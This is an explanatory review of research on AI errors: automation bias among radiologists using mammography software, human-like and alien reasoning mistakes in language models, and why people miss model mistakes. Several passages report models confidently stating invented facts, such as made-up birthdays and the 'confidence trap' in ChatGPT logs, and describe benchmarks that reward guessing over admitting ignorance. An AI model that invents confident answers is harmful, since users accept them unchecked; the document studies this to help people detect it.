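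If software misses 20% of cancers and the radiologist's miss rate on those cancers rises from 29% to 61%, the share of all cancers that both miss rises from about 6% to about 12%. This is only an illustration, because the researchers deliberately chose 60 mammograms of which the software got 28 wrong, and it would be wrong much less often in ordinary screening.

Automation bias may not explain the whole fall either. The set also included 14 cancer-free mammograms on which the software had raised a false alarm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software, up from 21% without it, whereas simply following the software would have led them to raise more false alarms. Perhaps they found a scan without marks reassuring but felt free to dismiss a mark they disagreed with. Or perhaps they had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions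 influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the research team as recommending that vendors concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. The team says this should not mean more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over scans with four or more marks and 25 seconds over scans with none.

Radiologists may follow wrong advice from software less often when they are shown the reason for it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when the advice came first, and in 17.8% when they had a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software. The heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, so practice could explain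 some of the improvement. The least experienced readers were again the most susceptible, though each experience group had only two readers.

In a 2025 study covered in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately overall with software than without it. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the software's marks during their normal work, so its results already include the effect of any automation bias. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead good radiologists, but the trial suggests that the software helped more than it harmed in one well-run programme. The balance could be different with less accurate software or less experienced readers.

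An older generation of software gives reason for caution. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames both the technology and the way people used and evaluated it.

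Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the software's output. The experiment he led with six radiologists gives this advice only weak support. When the radiologists read a scan first and then saw wrong advice, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases, only slightly less often than they went wrong when the advice came first (36.1%). Reading first may do more good if the radiologist also writes the answer down. Pesapane recommends recording every disagreement with the software, so that after a year a department knows where the software tends to fail on its patients.

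## Language models solving reasoning problems

Wrong answers to reasoning problems often point to the rule or association that produced them. This makes it easier to tell whether a person and a model erred for the same reason than it is when a radiologist and a program miss the same tumour on a scan. Psychologists have documented human reasoning errors for decades, so researchers have a detailed record to compare language models with. There is strong evidence that models commit some well-known human fallacies and that they also fail in ways that have no obvious human counterpart.

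### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many people call this argument valid: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be journalists. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when its conclusion is hard to believe: all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

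Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for it in five language models, including GPT-3.5 and several from Google. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. The main error in both groups was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people accepted such arguments 90% of the time. Even among arguments of the same kind, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too.

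The researchers also used a famous card puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D but pick the 3 instead of the 7, and even academic mathematicians get this kind of puzzle right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

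The models also did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five models the difference was only marginally significant. Their wrong answers were less human-like. They were less likely to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, as people often did, and more likely to choose a card like the F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Part of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

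The study shows that a system trained on text can acquire a human bias without anyone building it in. All five models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how strongly current models have that bias.

### Fallacies predicted by a theory

Another way to test for human-like errors is to start from a theory of how people go wrong. Suppose you know that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. When asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace, 60% of people in one dataset said yes. It doesn't follow, because John might have a queen and another player a jack, in which case Mary may not have an ace.

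According to the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), people make this error because they treat the two possibilities as candidate answers to a question and keep whichever best matches the next thing they learn. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they discard the second too early.

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used software that implements the theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They gave the problems to 38 models and calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. This share tended to be higher for models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers (rank correlation 0.36). Accuracy on the problems averaged 40.6% and was unrelated to the rating.

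Reversing the order of the premises doesn't change the logic, but it often prevents people from committing fallacies. It did the same for most of the models. With the premises reversed, GPT-4.5, for instance, correctly answered 68% of the problems where it had committed a fallacy.

A correlation of 0.36 is modest and accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' rankings. The researchers also limited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of thought. And they compared the models' errors with a theory of human error, not with people's answers to these 383 problems. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that, among models available in early 2025, the wrong answers of the better-rated ones fitted this theory somewhat more often.

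### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models the same short scenarios about a character called Ali and asked them to choose the more likely of two words to fill a gap. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both also tended to say that a wagon moves when Ali pushes on it while sitting inside.

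People were right on 71% of the questions. Of the 46 models compared with them, Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched their answers best, and it was right on 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and format, and the groups that people got wrong more often were mostly the ones Gemma got wrong more often (correlation 0.89). Within 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma's answers matched those of individual participants about as well as the participants' answers matched one another. This is strong evidence that Gemma and people tend to make errors on the same questions, but because Gemma was the best match of the 46, a typical model presumably resembles people less closely.

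A second group of 70 people later got another look at the questions they had answered wrong. They tended to repeat their errors and would even justify them, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

But some of the errors may be defensible. When the story had coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the equivalent answer for stew. People may have assumed that a story about stew mentions a stove because somebody is going to heat the stew, which is a sensible way to read a story even though it leads to the wrong answer here. On questions that varied only in such details, Gemma's answers still followed people's, but less closely (correlation 0.40). The models had picked up some of the same assumptions as people.

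The best models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1, which got 90% of the questions right, and GPT-5.2, which got 87%, avoided mistakes that people often made.

### Wrong rules in visual puzzles

Multiple-choice questions limit the mistakes a solver can make. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, avoided this by studying ARC, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and draws the result for a new grid. The researchers used 6,261 different wrong answers from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people, and collected 4,166 from two openly available reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

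For each wrong answer, the researchers looked for a rule the solver might have been following. They took a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model suggest small edits, and kept only the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors and a similar or slightly larger share of the models' errors.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most frequent wrong answer fits the simpler rule of colouring the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Choosing the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for both people and the models. Both also tended to settle on rules simpler than the correct one, and the models simplified more when they reasoned less.

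The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by counting the operations in each program. They compared errors on the same puzzle and measured success by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For all the models together, the classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69. The table shows the results by model.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors based on the wrong feature | AUC for telling its errors from people's |
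|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 63.7% | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 61.6% | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| People | 59.9% | 45.2% | |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 49.1% | 0.68 to 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 42.6% | 0.68 to 0.77 |

For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers did not reliably beat guessing. This is good evidence that these configurations' errors take a similar form to human ones, but it doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable. Counts of operations describe a rule only coarsely, so a classifier that used more detail might do better. The comparison also covers only the 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration made errors, and it excludes roughly half of all errors because the method found no program for them.

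People's and models' errors still differed in some ways. Extra arithmetic, such as doubling a number, appeared in 10 to 16% of each model's errors but about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. People's incomplete rules also tended to fit the first examples rather than the last ones, as if they had found a rule early and stopped checking. GPT-OSS-120B showed a weaker version of this pattern at high effort, and the other model configurations showed no consistent bias toward the first examples.

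The models' errors resembled people's much less in which puzzles they occurred on than in form. How hard a puzzle was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for the models (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34), and the models agreed with one another considerably more. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found a similar split for distorted images, where the models' errors resembled people's more in form than in which images they occurred on.

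### Common and rare answers

Studies that begin with known human fallacies can miss errors that people don't make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) began instead with how language models learn, which is mainly by predicting the next word in internet text. They reasoned that a model should be more accurate when the correct answer is a common kind of text, even on mechanical tasks, where this should make no difference.

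One test used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When asked to put a list of words in reverse order, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

How common a task is also affects how well models do it. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts by 12, because people use the 13-place shift to hide jokes and spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message had a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

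This error is alien in both where it occurs and what it looks like. A person who can count back 13 letters can also count back 12, and someone who miscounts will produce a misspelt word rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the effect to the way next-word prediction depends on the probability of word sequences, and notes that McCoy and colleagues derived it with Bayes' rule. In simplified form, the rule gives:

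probability of an answer given the message ∝ how well the answer fits the message × how common the answer is

Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the correct answer fits the message ten times as well as some wrong sentence. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common, it comes out ten times as probable as the correct one. If the model decoded perfectly, the wrong sentence would not fit at all, and its frequency would not matter. So the effect of frequency should shrink as a model becomes more reliable at the task.

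That is roughly what happened with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a preview version from September 2024. The table compares o1's accuracy on the cipher with GPT-4's.

| Model | Least likely answers | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 13% | 51% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 47% | 92% |

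o1-preview was far more accurate than earlier models on both kinds of message, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. Earlier models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letter of each word than from the second letter, whereas o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. The gap returned when the researchers made some of the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

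McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that they expected models to find difficult, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The figures also come from 2023 and 2024 models, and current models may do much better.

### Driving to the car wash

A more recent failure involves a question about a car wash. The user wants to get a car washed at a place 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The chatbots that told a software engineer to walk to the repair shop had failed a version of this question. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published on the website of Opper, a company that sells access to language models, Wunderlich reports that the company asked 53 models the question ten times each. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4) said "drive" every time, 15 did so some of the time, and 33 never did.

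Newer models sometimes did worse. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

This error may be less alien than it looks, because people also do badly on the question. The company had 10,000 people answer it, and only 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others were probably clicking without reading, but if everyone who read the question had answered correctly, 57% of the participants would have had to choose at random to produce this result. Some people probably did make the same mistake as the models.

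The models evidently contain the information that a car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. The model got none of 20 attempts right when given only the question. It got 85% right when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, but only 30% when told about the car and where it was parked.

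A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 attempts. But when the instructions were part of longer prompts like those companies use in products, it scored 0% with one prompt and 30% with another. These are small experiments on a single question, but they suggest that a model can know the relevant fact and still not use it.

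Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found the same problem in a much larger set of questions. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out for an everyday reason, and included numbers to prompt a calculation. Some requests involve filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and others involve paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, pointing out the impossibility and declining the task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5% and the weakest model in 8.8%.

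Some models identified the problem but went ahead anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of cases. When later asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models could usually state it.

The researchers kept the questions that a strong model had failed, so these scores greatly overstate how often such failures happen in normal use. But they show that a model can learn to answer the original car wash question and still have the general weakness behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered that question correctly ten times out of ten but avoided only 44.5% of these traps. Models released later in 2026 may do better.

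This kind of failure has a human parallel. Children who say that the white of an egg is called "yolk" know what a yolk is, but the preceding questions have primed them to say it. A short distance seems to have the same effect on a language model, which has presumably read a great deal of advice to walk instead of driving. The triggers differ, however. Few people would calculate the cost of filling an electric car with petrol just because they were given the price per litre.

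### Errors in school mathematics

The ARC study compared errors one puzzle at a time. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at how varied the errors were. It used 224 solutions that high-school students had written in exams, 16 for each of 14 problems, and another 224 solutions to the same problems written by a range of language models. Experts marked both sets and identified the wrong steps.

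The researchers compared these steps using a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The language models' errors lay closer to their nearest neighbours than the students' errors did (an average distance of 0.114 compared with 0.176). The models' errors also formed more clearly separated clusters, while the students' were more spread out. Another language model was much worse at predicting the next steps in the students' flawed solutions than in the models' flawed solutions.

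AI graders also had more trouble with the students' solutions than with the models'. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as the expert to 67.6% of the model solutions but only 37.7% of the students' solutions. A second human marker agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of student solutions. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly misjudged student solutions in a standard style, 89% were still badly misjudged, so untidy presentation was not the main reason for the difficulty.

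Part of the contrast probably comes from how the researchers obtained the models' solutions. They told the models to write as students, so some of the mistakes may be a model's idea of what a student would get wrong. They also used models of varying ability to imitate the range in a class. Several solutions to the same problem may have come from the same model, which would make the errors more alike.

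Errors that cluster tightly are not necessarily alien. If a class makes 20 different mistakes on a problem and a set of models repeatedly makes only three of them, the models' errors are much less varied than the students', but a teacher would recognize each one. The study is good evidence that these models' errors can't stand in for those of a class of students, but weaker evidence about whether a teacher would find any particular error strange.

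### Why models make both kinds of error

Lampinen and colleagues describe two plausible explanations for the human-like errors. Models may copy fallacies from the people who wrote their training text, or models and people may separately learn the same habit because it is useful. Most of what people read and hear is believable, so favouring believable conclusions usually helps a person to be right and a model to predict the next word. Removing bad arguments from the training text should reduce the bias if the first explanation is correct, but would do little if the second is. Lampinen and colleagues suggest settling the question by changing what models are trained on, which their study did not do.

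Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a cause in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not affect the answer, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain. Others responded to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. So the models represented the abstract relations, but they resembled people mostly because they were sensitive to such details. The researchers think people reason in a similar way, though they could not test this directly.

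Next-word prediction accounts for many of the stranger errors. McCoy and colleagues compare these errors to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to walking upright with a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a model's training to predict text still affects its answers on other tasks, such as decoding a cipher or counting letters. GPT-4, for example, correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered "30" for a string of 29, apparently because the number 30 is much more common in writing.

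Tokenisation, the division of text into words and parts of words, makes such tasks harder. A person counting the letters in a word can see each one, but a model receives the word as one or a few tokens and must have learned how each token is spelled before it can count the letters.

The same tendency may cause both human-like and alien errors. When a language model is uncertain, it tends to produce whatever is common in its training text. The error looks human when this is what most people believe or would expect, and alien when it is a frequent number or a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the question.

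Training models to reason at length has reduced errors of both kinds. It nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks in the original tests of o1, and it probably helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 avoids many everyday mistakes that people make. But it has not worked equally well on every test. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions right and avoided only 23.8% of the traps set by Wu and colleagues.

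The studies seem to disagree about whether better models make more human-like errors, largely because they measured different things. Richardson and colleagues found that higher-rated models did, and LeGris and colleagues found that the errors of the more accurate models were the hardest to tell from people's. Both studies looked only at the form of wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan measured whether the same questions were hard for models and people, and found that the most accurate models were less like people. A model that correctly answers most of the questions people find hard cannot match people on this measure, just as κ cannot be high when one of two observers is almost never wrong.

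A model's errors can therefore become more human-like in form while it fails on fewer of the questions that people fail on. This could make the errors harder to catch, because a reader inclined to accept a believable conclusion may well accept it from a model too, and has little reason to check the answer to a question that people find easy.

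## Foreseeing and noticing a language model's mistakes

A supervisor who can't check every answer has to decide which ones to check. People usually decide this for a colleague's work from a few observations, since someone who got one tax return wrong will probably have trouble with a similar one. This works with a language model only if it makes mistakes where people expect them. Otherwise, people have to notice each mistake after the model has made it.

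### Expectations based on one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

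People left their estimates unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted from the text of the two questions whether an estimate would change, with an AUC of 0.81 (guessing scores 0.5). According to its predictions, people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, if a model fails an easy question about colours, people become less confident that it can answer a hard chemistry question, but if it gets the easy one right, their confidence rises little. This is a reasonable way to judge a person, because people who fail easy questions rarely answer hard ones, but it works less well for a system with jagged capability.

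If people generalise wrongly about what a model can do, a stronger model can give them worse results. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who has tried the weaker model gives it only arithmetic, but a user who has seen the stronger one solve multivariable problems gives it all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the weaker model gets all 100 of its questions right and the stronger one gets 200 out of 300. A third of the stronger model's answers are therefore wrong, even though it is at least as good as the weaker model on any question.

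To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. If *b* is the probability that people give a model of answering a question correctly, the score is:

score = [sum of *b* over right answers + α × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers] / [number of right answers + α × number of wrong answers]

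The weight α represents how serious a mistake is. A user who relies on a model whenever it seems at least 50% likely to be right has an α of 1, and one who requires 99% has an α of 99. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the highest score at 99% (0.392).

This reversal is evidence that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model, but it doesn't establish that relying on GPT-4 would do more harm overall. When α is 99, wrong answers dominate the score, so it roughly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model fails. On that reading, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The formula also divides by the number of wrong answers,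 so making fewer of them barely improves a model's score.

The participants also saw only one answer before they judged. Someone who has used the same model at work for months has much more evidence to judge from, although each new version may make some of it outdated.

### Difficulty as a guide

A simpler rule would be to trust a model on easy questions and check it on hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the latest of them versions of GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. From a survey of what people find hard, the researchers estimated the percentage of people who would fail each question. The estimate was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 35%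 for adding 24,427 and 7,120.

The models did worse on questions that people consider harder, and the correlation was high in nearly every case. This counts against Schneier and Sanders's suggestion that language models' errors are spread fairly evenly. People do have some idea of where a model is likely to fail, though how accurate it is probably depends on the task. In the ARC grid puzzles, how hard a puzzle was for people only weakly predicted whether the models would fail it.

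But the models were rarely reliable, even on easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. The one clear exception was GPT-4 in science, where it got almost all the easy questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when the user types the sum with a plus sign.

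Even a low error rate on easy questions can matter, because people ask so many of them. Suppose an office asks a model 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the model answers 97% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. It makes 27 errors on easy questions and 40 on hard ones. Staff who check only the hard questions will miss 27 of the 67 errors, even though they correctly judged which questions were hard.

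The paper's title calls later models less reliable, even though they gave more correct answers. The researchers sorted answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, counting any reply that doesn't answer the question as avoidant. Early models often avoided questions, while GPT-4 almost never did. Wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance, and the later models were not consistently more likely to avoid harder questions. Much of the early avoidance was irrelevant text rather than deliberate caution, but it made the older models' failures easier to see.

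In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could tell were hard. They were reliable enough only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but checking which city is the largest within 98 kilometres of Altea in Spain requires a map and population figures. Most participants were not experts, so professionals might do better in their own fields.

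None of the 32 models reasoned at length before answering or used outside tools. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by slightly later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes and give no error rates. The everyday traps that Wu, Xue and colleagues set for models in 2026 are more recent evidence that models can't be relied on to get easy questions right. However, they chose traps that models fail, so current models could still answer nearly all ordinary easy questions correctly.

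### Consultants who used GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Their work depended on good judgement, whereas survey participants lose nothing by misjudging a model. The researchers gave some consultants GPT-4, some GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it, and the rest no AI.

About half of the consultants worked on tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning its launch. In the 2023 working paper, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

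The other consultants had to advise an imaginary company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with its managers. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction. But the AI users' written recommendations got higher marks for quality, so a client would have had little reason to suspect them.

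These were able people working in their own profession, and most of them would have solved the case without GPT-4. They evidently did not foresee that it would mislead them, and many did not notice when it did. The introduction did not help and may have made them more confident in the tool. Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, with no obvious sign that one was unsuitable for GPT-4.

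The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and people would get right, so the loss of about 19 percentage points doesn't measure how often AI makes consultants worse. The study also tested a model from early 2023. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) marks the paper's formal publication in *Organization Science* in March 2026, but the published version adds no newer models. A current model might well read the interview notes correctly, but other tasks would still be beyond its abilities, and consultants would have to find out which ones.

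### Failures that users don't mention

It is hard to study whether people notice a model's mistakes in everyday use, because they don't complain about the ones they miss. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for these unnoticed mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They used 100,000 English conversations, excluding immediate refusals and attempts to misuse the system.

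They judged that 62,557 of the conversations contained a failure, a broad category that includes both false answers and answers that missed the point. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12%, the user corrected the model, complained or repeated the request, and in the remaining 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

Language models judged the conversations, because no person could read 100,000 of them closely. Three models first tagged each turn of a conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read only a summary of the tags and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. When GPT-5.4 did the same for a sample of 10,000 conversations, the two models agreed closely (κ = 0.84). They agreed less when they read the conversations instead of the tag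 summaries (κ = 0.62).

The figure of 0.84 means that two models drew similar conclusions from the same summary, but the summary could still have been wrong. The models that did the tagging agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49) on whether an answer contained a factual error. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations themselves while developing the categories, but the high agreement rates compare one model with another, and two models can make the same mistake.

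The 79% also includes failures that users may have noticed, so it doesn't measure how many they overlooked. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and someone who recognizes a bad answer and closes the window gives no sign of having noticed. The most common pattern among the silent failures was a conversation that stopped without having met the user's need. Among conversations with more than one message from the user, the silent share fell to 50%. That is probably a better guide to how often people miss a failure, though some users may notice a problem and carry on without mentioning it.

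Another common pattern, more relevant to the recognition test, is what Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, in which the model states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. The false statement is often very specific or names a source that sounds real. This pattern occurred more often than all the failures that users openly reacted to combined. Open reactions were most strongly associated with software development, where a program that doesn't run exposes the mistake and the user often knows enough to object.

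To find out whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers had four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. This is a large improvement, even allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 judging some of its own answers.

Potts and Sudhof also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This finding carries little weight, because no user saw the new answers or could have reacted to them. Better models could make people worse at noticing errors, because people stop expecting rare errors, or better at it, because the remaining errors stand out. The experiment can't show which is true.

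In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also tended to confuse correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the harder tasks. Still, the results suggest that telling people to look for errors may not be enough when answers take a lot of work to check.

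### Why models guess

People would catch a language model's mistakes more easily if it answered "I don't know" when it didn't have the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains why models so often make up an answer instead. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

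Part of the cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words correctly. Birthdays don't follow any pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read, and one mention may not be enough. The theory gives a rough lower limit on the resulting errors:

share of wrong answers ≥ share of facts that appear once in the training text − miscalibration − small corrections

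If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model trained on that text, before any further training, to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. When many people appear only once in the text, it probably never mentions many others.

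Miscalibration appears in the formula because a model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know". Its probabilities would then match the text it learned from poorly, and this stage of training penalises that mismatch. For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that invented answers are inevitable. A program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent anything.

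Later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models discourage it by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. Of ten widely used tests that the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit.

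Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and a model gains by guessing only if it is more than 50% sure. With a nine-point penalty, it must be more than 90% sure. Some exams for people already do this, including India's entrance tests for engineering and medicine.

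The comparison with students makes these errors look less alien. A student who doesn't know a date may also write down a plausible one, for the same reason. But people learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, and a competent person asked for a colleague's birthday would be unlikely to name three different dates. The model guesses as a student would in an exam, even in situations where guessing does harm.

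This part of the explanation is an argument from incentives. The paper doesn't train models under the two scoring rules and compare them, so it doesn't show how much of the problem better scoring would remove. The theory also covers only some kinds of falsehood. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, from 2024, defines a fact by the documents a model learns from, whether or not the statement is true. A model that repeats a popular myth from those documents would not be hallucinating in that sense. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text for their main result and treat copied errors as a separate cause. Readers may miss a copied myth because they believe it too, but they can easily look up an invented birthday.

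### Confidence as a warning

Calibration determines whether a reader can use a model's confidence to decide what to check. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a forecaster who is often unsure can still be perfectly calibrated.

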